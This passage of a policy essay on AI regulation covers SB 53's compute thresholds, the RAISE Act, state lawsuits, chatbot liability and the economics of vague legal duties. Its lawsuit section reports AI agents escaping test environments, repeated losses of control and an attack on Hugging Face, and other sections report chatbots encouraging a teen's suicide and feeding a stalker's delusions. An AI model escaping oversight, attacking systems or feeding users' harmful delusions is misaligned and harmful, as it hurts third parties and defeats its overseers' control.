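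The statute's definition of a frontier developer supports the opposite conclusion. It covers a person who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold. B used only 2 × 10^25 operations, so on the most natural reading it is not a frontier developer. A is not one either, because its own model stayed below the threshold. There would then be a frontier model on the market in California with no frontier developer, and nobody would have to publish anything about it.

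The state could reply that B must count A's computing power as its own, because the definition of a developer refers to the counting rule, which includes the original run. That would close the gap but put Airbnb at risk again. If A did the fine-tuning itself, there would be no doubt, because A would have used all 1.1 × 10^26 operations.

The EU would treat the example differently. A's model is far above the AI Act's presumption threshold of 10^25 operations, so A has duties from the start. B would become a provider only if it used more than a third of A's computing power, which is 3 × 10^25 operations.

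Curl sees a similar problem with *distillation*, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student can be nearly as capable and take much less computing power to train. Curl fears that developers could use distillation to escape SB 53, but they would avoid only some of its duties. A company that trains a teacher with 3 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer even if it never releases the teacher, and a large frontier developer needs a framework that covers the teacher's internal use. But the company could sell a student trained with 4 × 10^25 operations without publishing a transparency report, because the student falls below the threshold. A competitor that trained its own student on the teacher's answers might escape the law altogether.

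### Who may fix the definitions

Curl suggests counting all the computing power that went into a model but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. Under the statute, California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definition, and the legislature has to pass them, although Curl writes that the department can update it. The department's first report is due by 1 January 2027.

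An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, legislators removed this power to satisfy opponents. They also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The state's emergency services office can make rules only to let developers follow an equivalent federal incident-reporting requirement, if one is ever created, instead of California's.

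The Attorney General can still publish guidance, as Curl recommends. California judges would weigh it much as federal judges do under *Skidmore*, but would not have to follow it.

New York's regulators have more power. The final RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). IRMI, an insurance publisher, says the office may adopt rules "as needed" to implement the Act. For example, it could specify what a risk assessment must contain, or whose computing power counts when one company fine-tunes another's model. A rule that changed the 10^26 computing threshold would be much easier to challenge, because the legislature wrote that number into the statute. The office is also supposed to recommend amendments, which suggests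 that larger changes are for the legislature.

Marc Gilman, a compliance lawyer from an AI security company, became the first full-time employee of New York's AI oversight office in September, according to Spangler (2026), *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Developers were to start registering in November. With so few staff, the office will struggle to write detailed rules before enforcement begins in January. It also shares enforcement with the state's Attorney General, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models*, so the two could interpret the same words differently. Still, the office is the best placed in the US to fill these gaps without a lawsuit. Because New York's definitions match California's, companies would have good reason to follow a sensible New York rule in California too.

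Illinois has adopted the audits that California dropped. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. An auditor who has to report whether a developer followed its framework must first decide what the framework means. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor would have had to decide whether the framework required the extra safeguards. Audits could therefore settle many small questions every year, but their value depends largely on what the auditors check, as the PIP breast implant case showed.

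These decisions will help other companies only if those companies can read them. In California, incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments are exempt from the public records law, and the emergency services office will publish only anonymised totals and summaries. There are good reasons to keep details of dangerous capabilities secret, but Narayan proposes that states at least share reports with one another, through a platform that financial regulators already use.

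### California sues OpenAI

The first major case on how much care a developer must take when testing its models was brought under laws that don't mention AI. On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a state court in San Francisco over the attack on Hugging Face.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and that it missed or ignored signs for weeks that its agents had escaped. By its own account, OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face reported it. Bonta also says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over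 AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with blog posts, public information and redacted messages.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He said the company takes such incidents seriously and would keep working with Bonta's office on industry-wide safety standards. After *T.J. Hooper*, pointing to other laboratories has limited value as a legal defence. It may help OpenAI argue that nobody yet knows how to prevent such escapes, but the state could answer that a developer that cannot run a test safely can postpone it.

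The complaint's title page cites only the state's Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, but that doesn't rule out claims based on SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and a breach of almost any other statute can count as "unlawful". Some of Bonta's allegations overlap with SB 53's duties, notably that OpenAI broke its internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. If those policies were part of its published framework, breaking them could also violate SB 53.

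### What the state has to prove

The "fraudulent" branch is probably the easiest for the state to prove. The state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that the company meant to deceive or that anyone relied on them. According to the complaint, OpenAI had assured people that it tested its models in secure environments with constant monitoring. The judge can compare those assurances with the company's records without deciding how safe a test should be.

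The meaning of "unfair" is much less settled. Some California courts weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness, while others require the practice to conflict with a public policy found in a particular law. Under the second test, SB 53 could matter even if OpenAI never broke it, because the statute lists loss of control among the dangers the legislature wanted to address.

To prove a public nuisance, the state must show that OpenAI caused a substantial and unreasonable interference with a public right, and that the interference affected a considerable number of people. Nuisance law began with problems such as blocked roads and foul smells, but California courts have broadened it. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court upheld an order making paint companies pay to remove lead paint from older homes, because the companies had promoted the paint decades earlier while knowing it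 was dangerous. This helps explain why Bonta stresses what OpenAI knew in his complaint.

Unlike lead paint, which was on the walls of many homes, the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, so a judge may doubt that it was a *public* nuisance or that anything remains to clean up. Bonta responds that the tests continue and that any computer connected to the internet could be next. The word "unreasonable" also raises the same difficulty as Learned Hand's formula, because nobody can measure the risk well. The 80 losses of control are a starting point, but the number means little without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and how serious each escape was.

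California's AB 316, which Curl lists, has been in force since January 2026 and bars defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI therefore can't defend itself by saying that its agents acted alone, but it can still dispute that the attack was foreseeable or that its own conduct caused it.

The fines could be trivial or very large. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*. If each of 80 losses of control counts once against both defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company, the total is

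80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

But the Unfair Competition Law does not define "violation", and courts may count misleading communications instead. In 2022 an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either sum. If the judge required OpenAI to disconnect its test machines from the internet, for example, "proper oversight" would have a specific meaning for at least one developer.

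### Why use an old law?

Bonta could have sued under SB 53 alone, but that law fits the facts badly. Its duty to report a loss of control applies only if someone is hurt. Its duty to publish a transparency report begins when a company makes a model available to others, and most of the agents in July ran on an internal research model. The state would have had to show that OpenAI broke its own framework or made false statements about it, so the case would have depended on wording that OpenAI chose. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is higher, but it would probably apply to fewer violations.

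Courts have also been interpreting the Unfair Competition Law for decades, so a judge is less likely to find it too vague to apply. Prosecutors often use it to fill gaps in newer statutes. California's law on summaries of AI training data, which xAI is challenging, has no enforcement clause. The research institute LawAI expects the Attorney General to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law.

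OpenAI can object that California's legislature considered the risks of frontier models in 2025 and chose to require transparency, not particular safeguards, so a judge should not add safeguards under a general law. The California Supreme Court addressed a similar argument in *Cel-Tech* (1999). It held that nobody can use the Unfair Competition Law against conduct that another statute clearly permits, but that a legislature doesn't permit something merely by failing to forbid it. The 2025 law, SB 53, does not permit unsafe testing, so the objection will probably fail. OpenAI has a better argument that penalizing it would be unfair, because no ruling, rule or guidance specified how securely to isolate a test. That argument is stronger against fines for past tests than against an order about future ones.

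Other plaintiffs have also used general laws. In June 2026, Florida's Attorney General sued OpenAI under the state's trade practices law and for public nuisance, among other claims, and wants to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. After the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of states demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

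Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other nonprofits joined, goes furthest, targeting Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together. Private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property, but in 2023 the California Supreme Court let an organisation count what it had spent responding to the disputed practice as such a loss. The nonprofits argue that no reliable method exists to control frontier systems. If they are right, it is hard to see what safeguard a judge could order, short of stopping some of the work. Judges rarely do that to a whole industry without clear instructions from a legislature.

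### Is a chatbot a product?

Lawsuits by people harmed by chatbots have produced more law so far. These cases depend heavily on whether a chatbot counts as a product, because someone injured by a service usually has to prove carelessness.

The best-known ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024, following months of intense conversations with a chatbot on the app Character.AI. She blamed the app's design, including its lack of proper age checks. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case proceed. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in it. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech.

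Her distinction works well for a missing age check, which is a feature of the app. It is much harder to apply to a chatbot that flatters a user and encourages his delusions. The developer trained it to respond that way, which sounds like design, but the harm comes through its words.

The ruling also has limited weight. Conway was only deciding whether the case could continue, so she assumed that Garcia's factual claims were true. A federal trial judge's decisions do not bind other judges. An appeals court could have issued a ruling that was binding in its region, but Garcia and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026.

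A settlement is a contract, often with secret terms. No judge decides who was right or gives reasons, so later courts have no ruling to follow. Companies that expect many similar lawsuits can also settle the strongest cases and fight the weakest to judgment. The published law then comes disproportionately from cases that companies expected to win. Garcia had every right to settle rather than spend more years in court to clarify the law for other families.

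In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California state court in August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. Their claims include design defect, failure to warn, negligence and breach of the Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI denies responsibility and says Adam used ChatGPT in ways its terms forbid. It introduced parental controls about a month after the suit was filed. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 while Garcia's case was pending. As with the GDPR in Italy, both companies changed their products before any court told them what the law required.

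A more recent case was brought by a woman, suing as Doe, who was not using the chatbot. She says ChatGPT fed her stalker's delusions and helped him plan violence, and that OpenAI took no action on his account after she reported him. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* lists much the same claims as those in *Raine*. California has let bystanders sue over defective products since 1969, when its Supreme Court ruled for people injured by someone else's faulty car. If courts apply that principle to chatbots, it could also help victims of AI cyberattacks, most of whom will never have been customers of the developer. But the developer could reply that an unreleased test model is not a product because it was never sold.

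State governments are now also making the product argument. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports that two of Florida's ten claims are for product liability and calls them the most consequential.

### Washington's attempts to override the states

The federal government could still override much of this state law. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump tried to achieve some of the ban's effect through an executive order, which called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A White House official told Spangler that the most restrictive states should not dictate national policy. Hochul called Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility".

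An executive order cannot cancel a state law. The task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution, for example because it burdens trade between states or forces companies to speak. The order also directed the FCC to consider a national reporting standard for AI that would override state ones. The FCC would first need to show that Congress gave it authority over AI developers, and after *Loper Bright*, judges would not defer to its view on that question. In 2019 it failed to override state net neutrality rules, which are much closer to its usual work.

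Congress can override state law. According to Barmann, a comprehensive AI bill supported by companies including OpenAI and Anthropic was still before Congress in mid-November 2026. If Congress overrides only state laws written specifically for AI, SB 53 and the RAISE Act could become unenforceable while the suit against OpenAI continues, because the Unfair Competition Law applies to every business. A broader ban on state regulation of AI development could end that suit too, but judges would have to decide whether a nuisance case about testing counts as regulation.

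## Does a vague duty make companies more careful or less?

OpenAI had no ruling or guidance on how securely to isolate a test of its agents. A company in that position might spend far more on isolation than a court would demand, or spend very little and hope that a court accepts it. Either choice can be rational, according to Craswell and Calfee's *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), a classic economic analysis. Much of the mathematics appears in an earlier working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission, Calfee and Craswell's *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985).

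### Why both responses make sense

Take an invented company that can test its product with low, middle or high care. The table gives all amounts in millions of euros.

| Care | Cost of care | Expected harm to others | Total for society | Company's cost, clear duty | Company's cost, vague duty | Vague duty, one violation in five pursued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 3 |
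| Middle | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 7.6 | 4.72 |
| High | 7 | 3 | 10 | 7 | 7.15 | 7.03 |

Middle care is best for society, because high care costs 3 more and reduces harm by only 1. If the law clearly requires middle care, a company that takes it owes nothing for the harm that remains. The company chooses middle care because its total cost is then 4, less than at any other level of care.

Now suppose the law requires only "reasonable care". The company expects a 100% chance that a court will find it liable if it takes low care, 90% if it takes middle care and 5% if it takes high care. Middle care then costs it 4 + 90% × 4 = 7.6, and high care costs 7 + 5% × 3 = 7.15, so the company chooses high care. The extra testing prevents little harm, but it cuts the chance of having to pay for the remaining harm from 90% to 5%.

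The courts in this example are strict, since they reject middle care nine times out of ten. If they rejected it only half the time, middle care would cost the company 6, and the company would choose it. But real companies can usually add a little care at a time. If spending 5 lowers the harm to 3.6 and the chance of liability to 10%, the company's cost falls to 5.36, so it still takes slightly more care than is best for society. Calfee and Craswell show that companies can take too much care even if courts err equally often in both directions.

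Weak enforcement reverses the result. If the authorities pursue only one violation in five, low care costs the company 1 + 20% × 10 = 3, so the company chooses low care. This is due to the weak enforcement rather than the vagueness, because under a clear duty enforced just as weakly, the three options would cost 3, 4 and 7, and the company would still choose low care.

Vagueness alone leads a company to take too little care when courts are so unpredictable that more care hardly lowers its chance of being held liable. If every case is pursued and the chance of liability is 40% with low care, 30% with middle care and 20% with high care, the company's expected costs are 5, 5.2 and 7.6. It therefore takes low care, although a clear duty would have led it to take middle care.

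Calfee and Craswell express the general condition in terms of risk, the opposite of care. Let x be the amount of risk a company takes, L(x) the expected harm and F(x) the chance of liability. L′ and F′ are the rates at which these rise as the company takes a little more risk. At x*, the level that is best for society, the company gains by taking more risk if

[1 − F(x*)] × L′(x*) > F′(x*) × L(x*)

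When a company takes more risk, it expects others to bear part of the extra harm, but it also raises its own chance of being held liable for the whole bill. Whether it ends up too careful or not careful enough depends on how the harm it expects others to bear compares with the added chance of liability multiplied by that bill. If the company knows roughly where courts will draw the line, a little extra care lowers its chance of liability sharply, so it tends to be too careful. If it has almost no idea, extra care barely changes that chance, and it tends to take too many risks.

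### What the model assumes

The company in the model cares only about expected profit, knows its odds in court and pays for the full harm if it loses. The last assumption matters a great deal. If a court charges the company only for the harm beyond what lawful conduct would have caused, the company pays almost nothing for falling just short of the legal standard, so it no longer has a reason to take too much care.

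Legislators often raise penalties when enforcement is patchy. In the example, multiplying damages by five would exactly offset the four in five violations that no one pursues. But it would also restore the costs of 11, 7.6 and 7.15, so the company would again take excessive care. The right multiplier depends on how quickly the chance of liability falls as the company takes more care, which legislators rarely know.

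Another assumption of the model is that the company can pay any damages it owes. Suppose the expected harm of 10 is a 1% chance of a loss of 1,000, and that middle and high care reduce the chance to 0.4% and 0.3%. A company with assets of 100 cannot lose more than that, so its expected liability falls to a tenth. Under the vague duty its options cost 2, 4.36 and about 7.02, so it takes low care. It would also take low care under a clear duty, where low care would cost 2 and middle care 4. This is a serious problem for AI, since the worst harms people fear would exceed any developer's assets. A regulator that can fine a company for poor testing before anything goes wrong avoids much of this problem.

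Companies have their own reasons to dislike vagueness. In the example, a vague duty raises the company's cost from 4 to 7.15, so it would be slightly better off with a clear duty to take high care, which costs 7. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, use similar reasoning to explain why large corporations sometimes accept less favourable rules as long as they are clear. An AI company that asks for clarity is therefore not necessarily asking for a weaker law.

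### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that employers use to decide whom to hire or promote. Each year the employer must have an independent auditor compare how the tool treats men, women and different racial groups. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The law doesn't forbid using a tool that does badly in the audit.

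The city council applied the law to tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection then had to decide how much assistance is substantial. It held two rounds of consultation, postponed enforcement twice and issued its final rule in April 2023, three months before enforcement began. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion.

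Suppose two employers use the same program to score applicants. The first gives the score a weight of 40%, and interviews and experience 30% each, so it needs an audit. The second gives the score 30%, and interviews and experience 35% each, so it doesn't. Applicants can't see the difference, and the city can't either unless it investigates.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 Cornell University students looked for the audits in the autumn of 2023, checking 391 employers and spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers verified the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the search had missed. In total, 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice for applicants.

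These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have given it too little weight for the law to apply. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell a violation from an exemption. Of the 26 employers that replied to the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample came mostly from firms that hire Cornell graduates, so it overrepresented professional jobs. The students also could not see notices that employers sent only after someone applied.

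The published audits looked suspiciously good. Of the 386 ratios they reported between one group's success rate and the most successful group's, only nine fell below the US agencies' four-fifths threshold. But in a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fall below it, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer that publishes a bad result gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination. An employer that publishes nothing risks a fine only if the city notices, and the fine is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation.

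New York City rarely enforced its hiring-software law in the first two years. The state comptroller, New York's public auditor, examined the responsible city department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the department had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The comptroller's staff also made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, and three-quarters of them never reached the department.

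The department has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, came from the Federal Trade Commission, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement from him. If that enforcement extends to hiring software, some employers may decide that publishing is now less risky than not publishing.

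The city had replaced the vague words "substantially assist" with a fairly precise test before enforcement began, so the wording doesn't explain all this. The problem was that the test depended on facts only the employer knew, and hardly anyone checked. The case therefore resembles the last column of the table, where weak enforcement produces low care whether the duty is vague or clear. A few employers were still cautious. One stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, and another published an audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool fell outside the law.

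### European companies without standards

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems come closer to testing the effect of vagueness itself, because companies had to prepare for them before the harmonised standards existed. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) draws on interviews with 23 organisations that build AI, including the French model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. The organisations had between 5 and about 4,000 employees.

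Companies' responses differed mainly by size and experience. Some growing start-ups in high-risk industries had been aligning their work with the expected standards since mid-2023, a year before the Act became law. Younger and smaller firms tended to put compliance off. One manufacturer could document how it developed its systems but did not know which methods for validating their performance would be acceptable. Kilian and colleagues also expect companies outside the high-risk category to follow the high-risk requirements voluntarily, to reassure customers and limit their liability.

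Firms estimate that compliance costs roughly €100,000 to €300,000 a year. A small company that spends €200,000 on its best guess at what the standard requires may have to spend it again if the guess is wrong. Waiting can therefore make sense even for a company that intends to comply. Calfee and Craswell's model leaves out the option to wait, because its company chooses once and then learns how the court rules.

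*“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), a study for the Bertelsmann foundation, drew on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups. It found that by the autumn of 2025 some companies were deliberately postponing full compliance until there were authorities to enforce the Act. Others described their products in ways that made them seem less regulated. Maria Zerhusen of Empion, a recruitment technology company, complained that "the ones who play by the rules are the ones who lose out".

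Vagueness also spread into contracts. Tiplu, which makes medical software, reported tenders requiring that a product "currently and in the future meets all legal requirements that may apply". A supplier can agree to such a clause without knowing what it has promised, and its engineers can't learn from the clause what to build.

Other companies avoided high-risk AI, even where they saw a market for it. In Calfee and Craswell's model, that would be a form of care. In their example, a railway whose sparks set fire to fields can lower the risk by fitting better spark arresters or by running fewer trains. Running fewer trains reduces fires, but abandoning a hiring tool may not reduce harm, because it leaves the decisions to recruiters, who may treat applicants better or worse than the tool would have.

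Both studies asked people what they were doing or planned to do, and neither measured whether any product became safer. The samples are too small to show how common each response is. The studies also aren't fully independent, since Robert Kilian co-wrote both. He sits on the board of the German AI Association, which supported the Bertelsmann study. According to *Making digital regulation work*, the association was also behind the first study, together with the General Catalyst Institute. The association's members would benefit from the later deadlines that Kilian and his colleagues recommended. But Kilian also runs a company that tests AI systems, and it would benefit from strict standards.

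The admissions of deliberate delay are still fairly credible, because companies have little reason to invent them. They also point to the same cause as in New York, since a firm that waits for an authority to exist is responding to a near-zero chance of enforcement. But the missing standards give it a second reason to wait, and interviews can't show how much each reason matters.

### Frontier safety frameworks

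California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice leave developers of the most powerful models to define much of their own duty in frameworks they write themselves. A developer can therefore lower its legal risk by testing more carefully or by promising less.

It is hard to tell from companies' safety frameworks whether the laws have made them more careful or less. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, all before the AI Act was in force, so a framework's existence today is weak evidence that a law produced it. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This loosened OpenAI's commitments, but it happened before the code was final and before SB 53 passed.

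A change toward more care fits the timing of the law better. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks its framework covers, two months after the final code required signatories, including Google, to assess that risk. Google may have planned the addition anyway, and a longer list of risks doesn't show that the company tests for them more thoroughly. Comparing what developers did before each release would give stronger evidence, such as how long outside testers had access and how often test results delayed a launch.

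### Does vagueness protect current practice?

Many critics fear that vague laws end up requiring whatever the industry already does. Someone has to decide what the words mean, and companies have the engineers and the existing methods. In *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*, Germany's digital industry association, Bitkom, openly asks standards committees to draw on existing industry practice "wherever possible". By contrast, the Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* (2025) warns that relying on such standards shifts regulatory power towards private actors.

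Vagueness may also protect the companies that already lead the market. Small firms told Kilian and colleagues that discussions in standards committees were "one-sided", and few of them took part. Companies in the Bertelsmann study said customers increasingly chose large suppliers, assuming they were more likely to comply. A start-up with a safer product may lose a sale to a better-known company if the buyer has no standard for comparing them.

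The opposite view is that a vague duty pushes companies to keep improving their care. Since *T.J. Hooper*, a US company cannot be sure that copying its competitors is enough to meet its duty. Suppose, in the earlier example, that a new testing method cuts the cost of high care from 7 to 4.5. High care now has the lowest total cost to society, at 7.5 against 8 for middle care. Under the clear duty, the company stays with middle care, because it costs 4 and the law requires nothing more. Under the vague duty, the company adopts the new method at a cost of 4.65, without any amendment to the statute.

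The case for vagueness is therefore strongest in a field like AI, where a precise requirement soon becomes outdated. But it depends on enforcement. If the authorities pursue one violation in five, the company with the cheaper method still chooses low care, which costs it 3, compared with 4.53 for more care. New York employers and the European firms that postponed compliance faced a chance of enforcement closer to this.

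The critics' argument applies mainly after somebody has filled the gap. If a committee writes current practice into a harmonised standard, a company that follows it gets the presumption of conformity and has little legal reason to do better until the next revision. An open-ended duty carries no such presumption, so a regulator or an injured person can still argue that a better safeguard was available. Small firms need the presumption most, because they can't afford a long dispute over what "appropriate" means. The case for leaving the duty open and spending public money on inspectors is stronger for the few developers of the most powerful models, which can afford both the research and the lawyers.

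## How long does gap-filling take, and how far does AI move meanwhile?

New York City had a workable definition of hiring software before it began enforcing its law, but in most of the disputes covered so far, companies waited years for a settled answer. The waits are easier to compare on a single timeline.

The table below gives the time from the first public step towards an answer to the first answer that had legal force and that no court or regulator has since overturned. The first step can be a legislature's order to write rules, a request for a standard, a regulator's own inquiry, or a complaint. A European standard counts as an answer from the day the Commission cited it.

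| Open term | Clock starts | First guidance, rule or finished standard | Answer that lasted | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Artificial" voice, applied to AI (US) | November 2023 | February 2024 | February 2024, FCC ruling | 3 |
| Cybersecurity of connected devices (EU) | August 2022 | 2024 | January 2025, cited standard | 29 |
| Quality management for high-risk AI (EU) | May 2023 | July 2026 | October 2026, cited standard | 41 |
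| Gravel fit for its intended use (EU) | July 1998 | September 2002 | March 2003, cited standard | 56 |
| Automated "decision" (EU) | October 2018 | October 2017 | December 2023, judgment | 62 |
| "Meaningful information" (EU) | By October 2019 | October 2017 | February 2025, judgment | At least 64 |
| "Identifiable", for coded data (EU) | Late 2019 | 2007 | September 2025, judgment | About 70 |
| "Impair", for phone networks (US) | February 1996 | August 1996 | June 2006, judgment | 124 |
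| Autodialer (US) | 2002 | 2003 | April 2021, judgment | About 220 |
| Broadband's legal category (US) | 2000 | 2002 | January 2025, judgment | About 290 |
| Personal data inside AI models (EU) | September 2024 | December 2024 | None yet | 27 so far |
| Article 55 duties for powerful models (EU) | September 2024 | July 2025 | None yet | 27 so far |

Six of the ten finished cases took more than five years. Counting from the date of each law instead would have the odd result of making the FCC's ruling on AI voices the slowest, at 32 years, because Congress wrote the word "artificial" in 1991.

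Guidance usually came much sooner than the final answer. With standards, though, most of the wait is for a finished text. Providers of high-risk AI waited 38 of the 41 months for one.

These cases are not a fair sample, because they lean towards slow disputes. Most are well known because large companies fought over them for years, while a question that a regulator settles with one email leaves no judgment to write about. In The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012), the law professor Cary Coglianese warns that hand-picked cases can't show how long rules usually take, or what delayed the slow ones. The last two rows have no final figure yet, and leaving them out of an average could create a smaller bias in the other direction, making the process look quicker than it is.

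### What larger samples show

*Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by GAO, the auditors who work for Congress, covers all 58 significant rules that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010, so its sample isn't hand-picked. OSHA took 93 months on average to issue a rule, with a range of 15 months to about 19 years.

*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) studied rulemaking at the Department of the Interior, which manages federal land and wildlife. After 1975, the department finished about 65% of its rules within a year of proposing them and about 90% within two years. Fewer than 1% took five years or more.

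The Yackees were testing a popular theory among American legal scholars, that courts, presidents and Congress have added so many procedures that rulemaking has "ossified". They found that the share of rules the department finished within 200 days fell from about 80% to about 40%. But they doubted this was a serious problem, partly because officials now explained themselves better. The average final rule from the National Park Service grew from 849 words to 4,014. According to The Regulatory Review, the Yackees had earlier analysed 14,495 rules from across the federal government and estimated that most took well under two years.

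Pierce (2012) replied in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* that nothing in the Interior study contradicts the ossification theory. He also questioned the study's data and the period it covers.

The findings conflict partly because the Yackees and GAO start counting at different points. The Yackees start when an agency publishes a proposal, while GAO starts when OSHA first announced that it was working on the subject. On average, 54 of GAO's 93 months passed before OSHA proposed anything, so a study that starts at the proposal misses more than half of the wait.

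The remaining 39 months are still far longer than Interior usually needed, probably in large part because of the subject matter. One of Interior's rules dealt with signs and structures in a park opposite the White House. OSHA's rules can impose costs on whole industries, and courts review them unusually strictly. Interior was also slower when science and politics mattered. Its wildlife agency finished nearly all of its ordinary rules within a year, but slightly under 60% of its endangered species rules.

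A rule on how to test frontier models would resemble OSHA's rules more than one about park signs, because the science is unsettled and the companies can afford to sue. OSHA's average may be too low, since GAO counted only finished rules. OSHA had been working on silica dust since 1997 and still had no final rule when GAO reported in 2012. Timetables seem to speed up rulemaking considerably. Congress or a court set one for nine of the 58 rules, and those took about 55 months on average, so the other 49 took about 100. But Congress also excused at least three of the nine from some of the usual steps.

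### The EU's courts and standards bodies

The EU's top court is faster than the table suggests. *Judicial statistics 2025* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) reports that preliminary rulings took 16.9 months on average, down from 17.2 in 2024. But that average covers only the time a case spends at the court. OQ's case against SCHUFA spent 26 months there and CK's case about her phone contract spent 36, after both women had been through a regulator and a national court.

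The same statistics give a rough estimate of how long it could take to settle whether the AI Act covers tests of unreleased models. Suppose the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI this winter and fines the company in December 2027. In 2025 the General Court took 16 months on average to decide a case, and the Court of Justice took 15.1 months to decide an appeal. At those speeds, a final ruling would come in about July 2030, four years after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It would probably come later, because the averages include many much simpler cases.

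The three standards in the table took 42 months on average from request to citation. Three is too few to generalise from, and one case as slow as the cement standard's revision would raise the average sharply.

### How to measure the speed of AI

Progress in AI has no natural unit, so it is hard to compare with the months it takes to fill a gap in a statute. The most widely used measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR hires skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, at which it should succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon measures how difficult the work is, not how long the model works, and models usually finish several times faster than people.

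In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196.5 days (about six and a half months) since 2019, and every 130.8 days (a little over four months) for models released since 2023.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models were weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

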